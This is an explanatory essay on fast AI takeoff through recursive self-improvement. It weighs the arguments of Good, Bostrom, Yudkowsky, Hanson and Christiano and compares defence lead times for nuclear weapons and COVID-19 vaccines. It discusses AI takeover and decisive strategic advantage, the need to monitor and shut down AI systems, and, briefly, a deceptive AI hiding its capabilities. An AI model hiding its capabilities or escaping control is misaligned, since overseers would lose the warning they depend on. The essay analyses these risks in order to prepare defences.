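# Fast AI takeoff through recursive self-improvement and the time left to build defences

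## The argument that self-improving AI would leave little time for defence

Recursive self-improvement is feedback in which more capable artificial intelligence (AI) speeds up the making of still more capable AI. A weak form already occurs when a programmer uses an AI coding assistant to help build its next version. The feedback could also become strong enough to cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress at the earlier pace happen in months or less. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability at research to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts months or less. Authors set that limit differently, so one writer can call a takeoff slow when another would call it fast.

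Much of the worry about a fast takeoff concerns time. People have usually learned to handle a dangerous technology after meeting the danger, through accidents, inquiries, better equipment and new law, and this takes years. If AI went from useful to overwhelmingly capable within one year, most of that work would come too late. Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. AI systems can do AI research, or soon will.
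2. Past some level of ability, the feedback sustains itself: AI progress keeps speeding up even if human researchers and computing power stop growing.
3. Progress then outruns the building of defences.
4. Nobody can repair a failure at that stage.

It follows that people would have to build most of their defences before the takeoff begins.

Premise 1 can be true to different degrees. One way to measure this is uplift, meaning how many times more research a person gets done with AI than without it. The level of ability in premise 2 is the critical threshold, where acceleration becomes self-sustaining. That acceleration could be mild. If AI progress sped up by a few per cent a year, premise 2 would be true but nobody would need to hurry, so premise 3 requires a further claim about how strong the feedback is. Premise 4 concerns recovery, the ability of survivors to repair the damage, learn from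 it and stay in control of what follows. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Steven Adler describes the book's contrast with spaceflight. After a failed landing, engineers lose a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars and then try again, whereas a failure to control superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans in nearly every field) might leave nobody to try again.

### Where the idea came from

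Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the expectation that AI would quickly surpass humans to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, described a mechanism for this in 1959 and named it in 1965.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion is less certain than Good claimed, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller amount until the gains dwindle to nothing. His argument requires what the philosopher David Chalmers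 later called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. Good's definition also doesn't specify a timescale, so the explosion could take an afternoon or a century.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good did not write its widely quoted paragraph as a warning. The paragraph says that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good had therefore noticed the control problem, but left the machine to solve it. Gizmodo pointed out that quotations almost always drop this condition, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's quotation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*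 (2013) stops just before it.

### Would one project run away from the rest?

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued over the mechanism in a long series of blog posts, which appeared later as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.)

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, whose staff use their tools to improve their tools. They keep the improvements to themselves until their costs are so low that they can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build this sort of rapidly improving tool set. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. They understood where computing was going long before almost anyone else, but they didn't come to dominate any industry.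 The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users. Ideas also leak between competitors, which keeps the leader's lead short.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's team had better tools but the same brains. People have improved their crops, writing and science for millennia without redesigning their brains, but he argued that an AI could rewrite its own design. It would make no progress until it reached a certain level of ability, just as a chimpanzee could not rewrite its own brain, but past that level each improvement would make the next one come sooner. This is premise 2, including the threshold. From this premise, Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction and concluded, "You can't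 count on warning, or time to react."

Hanson doubted this, arguing that a system able to alter its own workings might not know how to improve them. He added that if changes to the mind itself mattered as much as Yudkowsky believed, the arrival of humans should have raised growth rates far more than farming or industry did, yet on his reading of the data the three jumps were of similar size. He also objected that Yudkowsky's theory was new and untested, whereas economists had spent decades checking their theories of growth against data and against one another. Yudkowsky replied that those theories leave out the case in dispute. For instance, Hanson's own paper on machine intelligence and growth included cheap artificial workers but none that thought faster than a human.

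Engelbart's story is decent evidence about tools that help human researchers, but much weaker evidence about systems that replace them, because people with a better text editor still think at human speed. Hanson's point about the thousands of small insights still applies, at least for a while, because an automated researcher would also have to find them, and some would come only from use in the outside world.

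By 2013 Yudkowsky had described three possibilities. In the "fizzle", each further gain takes exponentially more effort and progress gradually stops. In the "combustion", AI joins the world economy and growth speeds up gradually, with no single system dominating; Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson. In the "explosion", the first system to get sustained returns from improving itself leaves all others behind. Yudkowsky cited human evolution as evidence for the explosion. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so greater intelligence did not seem to require exponentially more effort. When Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, Hanson called evidence of this kind far from sufficient.

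Hanson also expected rapid change. According to Yudkowsky, he forecast a world economy that would double in between a month and a year, compared with about 25 years at present. But Hanson denied that one project would outrun the rest of the world. In the combustion scenario, as Yudkowsky describes it, the upheaval is unprecedented but people have some chance to react.

### Bostrom's formula and the three speeds

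The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). In Bostrom's formula, the rate of change in intelligence equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if the effort grows or the difficulty falls.

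Bostrom thought that around human level, the effort going into improving AI would likely rise and the difficulty of improving it would likely fall. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading guide to the chapter by the researcher Katja Grace, sets out the reasons. Effort would rise because human-level AI would attract money and staff. Later the system would reach "crossover", after which its own work would drive most of its further improvement, so effort would rise with its ability. Difficulty might fall at the same time because a project could buy far more hardware, let the system read the whole internet, or find one last missing insight.

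Grace uses an example to show how far an ordinary feedback loop is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Its employees spend perhaps half a per cent of their working time searching, so the company saves 0.05 per cent of its labour and the next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, a difference too small to notice. To get an explosion, a project must supply most of what it needs for its own progress, and Grace thought the chapter gave too little reason to expect that soon. The extra hardware and the internet text would each help only once, and developers would probably have used them before reaching human level. More effort does not reliably produce more progress, either. Government funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but when Grace looked at measures of progress in the field, some of them stayed almost on trend during the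 spike.

Recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, is the other half of the fraction and matters as much. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the formula as an equation and tried two cases in which the system puts a fixed share of its intelligence into improving itself. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in step with intelligence, because the easy discoveries are made first, the two effects cancel and intelligence ends up growing by about the same amount each year, with no explosion. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to rise for diet, drugs and organisations, so Benthall's claim that Bostrom never mentions this possibility is too strong, but Bostrom did expect recalcitrance to fall for AI itself.

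Benthall also looked at one skill, prediction, and asked what a system could improve without outside help. Once its calculations are exact, it cannot make them more accurate, and it cannot run faster than its hardware allows. It has no intelligent way to choose better starting assumptions than the data support. To improve further, it needs new chips and new data from the outside world. These limits are real, but they would stop a takeoff only if they lay close to human ability, which Benthall does not show. Exponential growth is an explosion only if the doubling time is very short or keeps shrinking, although Benthall provisionally grants Bostrom that exponential growth is enough. The world economy also grows exponentially, without exploding in this sense.

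The formula helps people state what they disagree about, but it has no units and can't be used to predict a date. A later growth model improves on it by replacing recalcitrance with a measurable quantity, returns to research (*r*), which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If research is fully automated, progress accelerates when *r* is above 1.

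Bostrom distinguished three speeds of takeoff. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough to set up new institutions and test them. A moderate one lasts months or years, so people could respond but could not be confident that their response was good enough. A fast one lasts minutes to days. In that case, Bostrom warned in *Superintelligence*, "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost", and only the preparations already in place count. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and a slow one possible. A six-month takeoff is fast by the definition given at the start but moderate on Bostrom's scale.

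The speed of a takeoff also affects who ends up in charge. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as an advantage in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination". A laboratory four months ahead of its nearest rival would benefit little from that lead in a ten-year takeoff, but in a three-week takeoff it would finish before the rival began. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting in 2014 under Grace's *Superintelligence 7*, agreed that very fast change could give someone a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise, but otherwise saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Christiano thought that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave a project with a billion-dollar budget smaller than the world's militaries. Another commenter objected that a project might steal resources it could not earn.

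The argument about defences does not require an AI to dominate the world. If a system wrecked civilisation and was itself destroyed as a result, premise 4 would have come true even though the system never held a decisive strategic advantage.

### A gradual takeoff can still be short

Christiano became the main critic of the view that takeoff would be sudden with a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*. The blogger Scott Alexander reconstructs the essay and the later dispute with Yudkowsky in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four years must end before that one year starts, because any year in which output doubles also falls within a four-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year,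 compared with a little under 3 per cent today. Christiano's slow takeoff would therefore be the fastest economic change anyone has lived through.

The forecast is based on the idea that whoever can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly worse version a bit earlier, and that this version would have been nearly as useful. By this reasoning, AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it, and will already have changed the economy by the time the better AI arrives. Yudkowsky accepted this order of events but disputed the interval, which he argued might be a month or even an hour.

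Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed most about whether the evolution of human intelligence suggests a fast AI takeoff. The number of neurons rose about fourfold from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee, and not much changed. It rose about fourfold again from chimpanzee to human, and humans developed language, mathematics and nuclear weapons. AI might make a similar leap in ability after a run of unremarkable upgrades. Christiano answered that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for skill at technology, so large possible gains could go unrealised for millions of years, whereas AI companies look hard for anything that makes their products more useful. Alexander thought the analogy deserved little weight, which seems right because both men could explain the same facts. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

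AI progress can be both gradual and fast. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander compares it to the side of Mount Everest, where each point is barely higher than its neighbour but the slope is too steep to ski down safely. He is discussing a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year.

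Gradual and sudden takeoffs call for different preparation. In a gradual takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the worst dangers arrive. Researchers can test systems a little below human level and learn from their failures, and governments have time to get involved. But many companies and states shape the outcome, and none of them controls it. In a sudden takeoff, safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error on the actual system, but whoever holds the first such system can act without persuading anyone else. Alexander concludes that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should work on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more on being able to steer government and company policy. Raemon, a reader Alexander quotes, found the gradual world more frightening because the situation keeps changing before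 anyone can carry out a plan.

World output may also give defenders poor warning. Yudkowsky pointed out that regulators can keep self-driving cars off the roads for years while laboratory research continues, and that a deceptive AI could hide its capabilities. In either case, economic statistics would look ordinary until very late. Christiano's test measures how much AI has changed the economy, but defenders need to know how close AI is to being able to do irreversible harm. AI could reach that point before it has changed the economy much.

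### Two kinds of defence, and when they arrive

"Defence" covers two jobs. One is protection against dangers that AI makes easier for people to create, such as cyberattacks and engineered disease. These defences include secure software, disease surveillance, protective equipment and vaccine factories. Most of them are useful whoever attacks, engineers can start on them now, and even partial protection helps some people. The other job, which a country could fail at even if it did the first very well, is to keep control of AI itself. That requires ways to find out what aims a system has picked up in training, to watch what it does, to limit what it can reach and to shut it down. Some of this is ordinary engineering, but much of it depends on research that isn't finished, and the systems that researchers most need to study may not exist until shortly before they become dangerous.

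A defence is useful only if its lead time is shorter than the window for defence. Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build a defence until it works at the scale needed. A software fix that takes an engineer a day to write has a lead time of months if hospitals take months to install it. The window is the time between when a danger is clear enough for engineers to start work on a safeguard and when it can do irreversible harm. Good wrote in 1965 that the machine would have to be docile, but that was too vague for an engineer to start building anything.

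If people start building a defence when the danger becomes clear, it will be ready in time only if its lead time is no longer than the window before the danger arrives. With a lead time of four years and a window of one, the defence would be three years late, and later still if governments spent six months deciding. People could avoid this delay by shortening the lead time, slowing the danger down to lengthen the window, or deciding at least three years before the danger is clear, which means spending money on a defence against something that may never happen.

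An obvious objection to premise 3 is that AI that speeds up AI research should also speed up research on defences. For some defences it surely would. But the technology writer Kevin Kelly, in an objection that *Superintelligence 6* records, argued that faster thinking cannot speed up progress very much, because slower processes soon hold it back. Kelly meant this as a reason to doubt a fast takeoff, but it also applies to defences, perhaps more strongly. Running clinical trials, building factories and passing legislation all take calendar time. If AI can improve mainly through better software, the takeoff would avoid most of those delays, but physical defences would not. If AI progress has to wait for new chip plants and power stations, it would slow down too, leaving more time to build defences. Controlling AI poses a further difficulty, because the quickest way to get the safeguards might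 be to have AI systems design them, and people would then be relying on systems they do not yet know they can trust.

So the premises could hold for one danger and fail for another, and only particular cases can show which. We can ask four questions about each case. At what threshold did the process become self-sustaining? How fast did events move after that? How long did the defences take, from the decision to build them until they worked at the scale needed? If the defences had failed, could the survivors have repaired the damage and stayed in control of what happened next?

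## Nuclear weapons from 1938 to 1968

Nuclear weapons have an unusually exact threshold because physicists can write it as a single number. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the fission releases two or three more neutrons. Some escape, other atoms absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause further fissions. The neutron multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that one fission causes.

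If *k* is 0.5, a thousand fissions lead to 500, then 250, and the reaction dies out. If *k* is 2, a thousand lead to 2,000, then 4,000. The reaction is critical when *k* is 1, meaning each fission causes one more on average. Uranium atoms sometimes split on their own, and when *k* is 0.9994, each of these stray fissions starts a chain that averages about 1,700 fissions before it ends. The radiation then rises to a certain level and stays there, but when *k* is 1.0006, it keeps rising.

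### Chicago Pile-1

In late 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi stacked layers of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The graphite slowed neutrons, which made them more likely to split uranium. Physicists called the stack a pile, and it became the first nuclear reactor.

The team predicted the pile's critical size before they reached it. Every night they left indium foil near the centre of the pile, and in the morning they measured its radioactivity, which rose from 42 counts per minute at layer 15 to 12,400 at layer 54. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) explains that this reading would become infinite at the critical size, so the team divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading to get a number that would fall to zero there. It fell from 390 at layer 15 to 9.5 at layer 54. When they extended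 the curve, it reached zero at about layer 56, and they stopped building at layer 57.

Their original design was less accurate. According to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), the US government's official history, the pile reached the threshold when only partly complete, because earlier experiments had given values of *k* that were too low. The team discovered the error through its nightly measurements.

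On 2 December the team withdrew the control rods, which carried cadmium to absorb neutrons. They pulled the last one out in steps, and after each step the radiation rose and levelled off where Fermi had said it would. In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another 12 inches and correctly predicted that this time the radiation would keep rising. With all the cadmium out, *k* was about 1.0006. The first run reached half a watt, according to the Nuclear Museum, before safety rods dropped in automatically and stopped it.

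Accounts differ on how fast the reaction grew. Fermi's report gives a doubling time of roughly one minute, while most retellings give two. The longer figure may come from the report's "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which is the time the reaction took to grow 2.7-fold.

Delayed neutrons kept the growth slow enough for people to control. More than 99 per cent of the neutrons from a fission, called prompt neutrons, emerge almost at once and can cause the next fission within about a ten-thousandth of a second. The other 0.65 per cent come from decaying fragments, about ten seconds later on average. With *k* at only 1.0006, the prompt neutrons could not sustain the reaction by themselves, so its growth depended on the delayed ones, which stretched the average generation to about a tenth of a second. At 0.06 per cent growth per generation, the reaction took about 1,200 generations, or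 two minutes, to double. With the same *k* but no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi found it "rather easy" to hold the pile steady by hand, moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then. Any one cadmium strip could shut the pile down. The physicist Norman Hilberry, who stood by with an axe to cut the rope holding an emergency rod, recalled feeling "silly as hell", according to Argonne National Laboratory.

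### The chain reaction as a model for AI

Yudkowsky retold this story in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often pointed to how slowly AI research was going. Yudkowsky replied that the speed of research on a process is a poor guide to how fast the process will run once started. His example was Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, who dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before the pile ran. Yudkowsky also argued that steady inputs can produce an abrupt change. The physicists added bricks at an even pace, but a chain reaction that dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.9994 keeps growing at 1.0006.

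That second lesson applies to any feedback with a threshold. In the AI case, returns to research, *r*, correspond to *k*. Crossing the threshold doesn't by itself determine the speed, which in the pile also depended on how long each generation took. Someone who accepts the analogy therefore still has to find out how long one round of AI improvement takes and how far past the threshold the process will go.

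Yudkowsky called the analogy between a nuclear chain reaction and self-improving AI "inexact" in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post from his debate with Hanson. One neutron is much like another, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each gain needs a new idea. The pile's neutron multiplication factor, *k*, barely changed during a run, but the equivalent number for software could fall below 1, as in Yudkowsky's "fizzle", or keep rising.

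A reader replying to the post raised a difficulty that seems to me more serious. Fermi had a precise mechanism, stated a prediction in advance and confirmed it. Yudkowsky had no such model, so the story made a sudden takeoff plausible without giving it a probability or a date. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, the book that Adler reviewed, bases a warning on the same difference in understanding. The pile stood in the middle of a city with no containment building, and it was safe mainly because Fermi understood it. Nobody understands AI nearly that well. This is a good reason for caution near a possible threshold, though it is no evidence that the threshold is close.

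The pile came up again in a 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expects a slightly worse version of any impressive technology to come first. Yudkowsky pointed out that an almost-critical pile did come first, by about an hour. The chain reaction did change that quickly, but the half a watt it produced changed nothing outside the squash court. The government still needed factories, and according to an account from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, it was already negotiating contracts for production-scale reactors. The first bomb test came two years and seven months after the pile went critical.

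### How long the defences took

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and some physicists saw the military danger within weeks. In *Fermi on Chicago Pile-1*, Fermi recalled that he, Leo Szilard and a few others in the United States agreed privately in 1939 to delay publishing their findings. This first attempt at restraint collapsed that spring, when a French team under Frédéric Joliot published anyway. The United States tested a bomb in July 1945, six years and seven months after the discovery, and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki the next month. The Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949, although American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date.

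The main defences came much later. The table counts the years from the first test, and then the lead time proper.

| Defence | In operation | Years after July 1945 | Lead time from decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic radar line against bombers | 1957 | 12 | about 3 years |
| First radar station against long-range missiles | 1960 | 15 | under 3 years |
| Coded locks on US warheads in Europe | from 1962 | 17 | months for the first locks |
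| Washington–Moscow hotline | August 1963 | 18 | about 10 weeks |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | signed 1968, in force 1970 | 23 to signature, 25 to force | about 8 years to force |

Most of the delay was in deciding to build the defences. This delay was reasonable for the missile radar. The Soviet Union first flew an intercontinental missile in 1957, the United States ordered the radar in early 1958, and the first station was working before the Soviets could launch more than a handful of missiles.

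The delay in fitting locks to nuclear weapons is harder to excuse. In late 1960, a congressional delegation touring NATO bases found allied aircraft carrying American nuclear bombs, guarded by a lone American sentry. Harold Agnew, who had helped measure materials for Chicago Pile-1 as a young assistant, accompanied the delegation and pressed for a device that would make the bombs useless without a code. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe.

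The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a teleprinter link, which engineers could have built in 1945. Nobody built one until after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. During the crisis, American staff needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement in June 1963 and had the link running by the end of August.

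The Non-Proliferation Treaty took longer to put in place because many governments had to agree to it. The UN General Assembly called for such an agreement in December 1961. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs and promise to negotiate towards disarmament. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it now. The treaty is part of the reason, along with American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb programme, but I don't know of a convincing way to determine how much each contributed.

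### The Baruch Plan

Governments tried early on to control the bomb. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, from the uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

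The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with a ban and the destruction of existing bombs before any controls. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors and give up their own bomb project while the Americans still had a monopoly, and the Soviet proposal required the Americans to give up that monopoly with no means of checking what anyone else was building. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not get past the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

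Historians still argue about whether any version of the Baruch Plan could have succeeded. Stalin had already made the bomb a priority, and Baruch's insistence on removing the veto over penalties gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse. But the plan arrived early, when the United States had about nine bombs. By 1967 it had more than 31,000. The plan's failure suggests that early warning is not enough, because the diplomats had a clear danger and a detailed proposal and still could not agree on who should disarm first.

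### Why there was time at all

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either took enormous plants. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Other countries needed years to copy this, and their plants were large enough for spies, aircraft and later satellites to find. Yudkowsky contrasted this with AI in his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, writing that people lacked only the knowledge to build dangerous AI, since computers were already everywhere. The contrast is weaker now, because training the leading systems takes very large data centres.

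Defenders had to keep pace with factories, aircraft and missiles, not with the chain reaction inside a bomb, which is over in about a millionth of a second. The United States could destroy a city in 1945, but destroying a civilisation became possible only during the 1950s, with hydrogen bombs, thousands of warheads and finally long-range missiles. The window for defence therefore lasted something like 10 to 15 years, which is long compared with a fast takeoff. The locks, the hotline and the treaty all arrived around the end of that window or after it.

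No country has built a shield that can stop a large missile attack. An attacker can add warheads and cheap decoys, which are hard to tell apart in space, and the defender has to hit nearly everything. In 1975 the United States opened one site to protect its own missiles, but shut it within months. Its present system has a few dozen interceptors and is meant to stop a small attack from a country such as North Korea. In 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society, the professional body of US physicists, judged that even this limited defence would probably not become reliable within the next 15 years. The United States began a much larger programme, Golden Dome, the same year.

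Safety has instead depended on deterrence, meaning each side's fear of retaliation, and on restraint by the people in charge. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. *Reflections on Making the Atomic Bomb*, a forum essay, rightly points out that nobody could have counted on this in advance, or on only nine states having nuclear weapons. This record is evidence that deterrence works to some extent, but it can't show how close deterrence came to failing.

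### Two false alarms

On 5 October 1960, days after the new missile-warning radar in Greenland began operating, officers at the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado received warning of a massive Soviet attack. The radar beam had reached the moon, which was rising over Norway, and the computers had processed the echoes as missiles. The senior officer on duty, the Canadian air marshal Roy Slemon, asked where Khrushchev was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, so an attack that day was unlikely.

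On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a bunker near Moscow, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he reported a false alarm. He later said that a real first strike was unlikely to begin with five missiles and that he did not trust the new system. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Reporting an attack would not have launched anything by itself, but Petrov's superiors would have had very little time to decide how to respond, at one of the tensest moments of the Cold War.

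In both cases a warning system built for defence created the danger, and an officer avoided it by thinking about what an enemy would plausibly do. The clues were there partly by luck, since Khrushchev might have been in Moscow and the clouds might have appeared on the screen as two hundred missiles.

### Would survivors recover?

Hiroshima and Nagasaki recovered. Trams were running on part of Hiroshima's network three days after the bomb, and by the late 1950s the city had passed its pre-war population. But perhaps 140,000 people had died there by the end of 1945, and those who rebuilt the city could get food, materials and workers from places that had not been bombed. A large nuclear war would leave far fewer such places, so the two cities are weak evidence about recovery from one.

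Hunger would probably be the main threat to survivors of a nuclear war. Burning cities could send soot high into the atmosphere, where it would block sunlight for years. In *Global Food Insecurity and Famine*, Xia, Robock, Scherrer and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate the effects of different amounts of soot. In their largest case, a war between the United States and Russia, more than five billion people would starve within about two years. A war between India and Pakistan could starve more than two billion. These figures assume that international trade in food stops.

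Researchers disagree about the amount of soot. Reisner and colleagues (2018), at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, simulated a smaller war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and others replied that the simulated target area contained too little fuel. A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the question in 2025 and found large uncertainties at nearly every step, from how cities burn to how societies would respond.

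Even the worst of these estimates leaves a great many people alive. *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) compared island countries and found that several, including Australia and New Zealand, could probably still feed their people. But New Zealand imports its refined fuel and most of its machinery, and its farms would have to manage without either. In a 2020 study of civilisational collapse, Luisa Rodriguez judged extinction very unlikely even if 90 per cent of humanity died, because hundreds of millions would remain, with stored goods and much of their knowledge.

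Rebuilding an industrial society would be harder than surviving. The philosopher William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), thinks people would probably manage it, but he worries about the supply of coal. The first industrial revolution ran on coal from deposits near the surface. People have already burned much of that coal, and survivors could not recover it the way they could scavenge metal from ruined cities.

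## COVID-19 and the vaccines of 2020

An epidemic has a threshold much like the one in Fermi's pile. The equivalent of *k* is the reproduction number, *R*, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. (It is unrelated to *r*, returns to research.) Most official estimates of *R* for COVID-19 were between 2 and 3 among people with no immunity who took no precautions, so the virus was well past the threshold of 1 from the start.

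As in the pile, the speed also depends on the length of a generation, which for a virus is how long people take to pass it on. Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in control of COVID-19*, point out that an *R* of 2.2 could fit an epidemic that doubles every 7.4 days or one that doubles in less than half that time. In early 2020 nobody knew which it was. A review of the first papers, *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters*, lists doubling times from 2.3 to 7.4 days. The slower estimates, which came from China, dominated the discussion. Pellis and colleagues found that confirmed cases in Europe doubled about every three days before governments imposed restrictions. Over a month, cases multiply by 32 if they double every six days and by about a thousand if they double every three.

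Officials were also working from old information. An infected person took about five days to develop symptoms and often another five to reach hospital, where Britain did most of its testing. Case counts therefore lagged behind infections by at least nine days, or three doublings. On 13 March 2020 the British government told people with symptoms to stay at home, and confirmed cases rose roughly eightfold before the advice had any visible effect. A government that tried mild measures first and waited to see whether each one worked could lose at least nine days each time.

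### Two weeks in March

England began voluntary distancing on 17 March 2020 and a full lockdown a week later. In *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues (2022) estimated what would have happened if both had started earlier. Before the measures took effect, confirmed cases grew by about 21 per cent a day, a rate that multiplies them by about 14 in two weeks (1.21¹⁴). If the same measures had started two weeks sooner and worked equally well, the first wave would have been about a fourteenth of the size.

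Their simulations, which also allow for random variation, give similar results. With a two-week head start, confirmed cases by 1 June fall from about 158,000 to 10,500, and deaths from about 46,000 to 3,000. With a one-week head start, there are about 12,000 deaths. In this model, the first week of delay added about 9,000 deaths and the second about 34,000.

The calculation assumes that people would have stayed at home just as willingly in early March, when few knew anyone who was ill. A more detailed model, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, found a smaller benefit. It estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths by 1 July from 48,600 to 25,600, and that waiting another week would have raised them to 132,800. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* also cites about 23,000 fewer deaths and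 concludes that the lockdown should have started a week sooner. In both models, a week's difference in timing greatly changed the number of deaths.

Lockdowns gave researchers more time to develop a vaccine, but they could not end the pandemic because they left most people without immunity and vulnerable to a second wave.

### Eleven months from genome to vaccine

The vaccines developed fastest used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine gives cells the instructions for one piece of a virus, and the immune system learns to recognise that piece. For COVID-19, the piece was the spike that the virus uses to enter cells. The table tracks Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech, which were first to develop one of these vaccines.

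| Stage | Date | Days since the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle on a design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
| Both vaccines enter large efficacy trials | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| Pfizer and BioNTech report that their vaccine works | 9 November 2020 | 303 |
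| Britain authorises it | 2 December 2020 | 326 |
| About half the world's people have had a dose of some vaccine | around November 2021 | about 660 |

Designing the vaccine took less than one per cent of the time to authorisation. If a computer had produced the design instantly, the vaccine would have arrived two days sooner.

Testing took most of the remaining time. Pfizer and BioNTech recruited about 43,000 volunteers, gave half of them a placebo, and then had to wait for enough of them to catch COVID-19 in their daily lives. In the final count, 170 had fallen ill, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 95 per cent. The two doses were three weeks apart, and the immune system needs a week or more to respond to each. American regulators also wanted at least half the volunteers followed for two months after their last dose to check for side effects.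 The companies got their results sooner because the epidemic worsened that autumn.

Developers of the COVID-19 vaccines saved time mainly by overlapping stages that normally run one after another. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could prepare factories during the trials. If the vaccines had failed, the money spent on those orders would have been wasted. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps in the 1960s, took about four years to develop.

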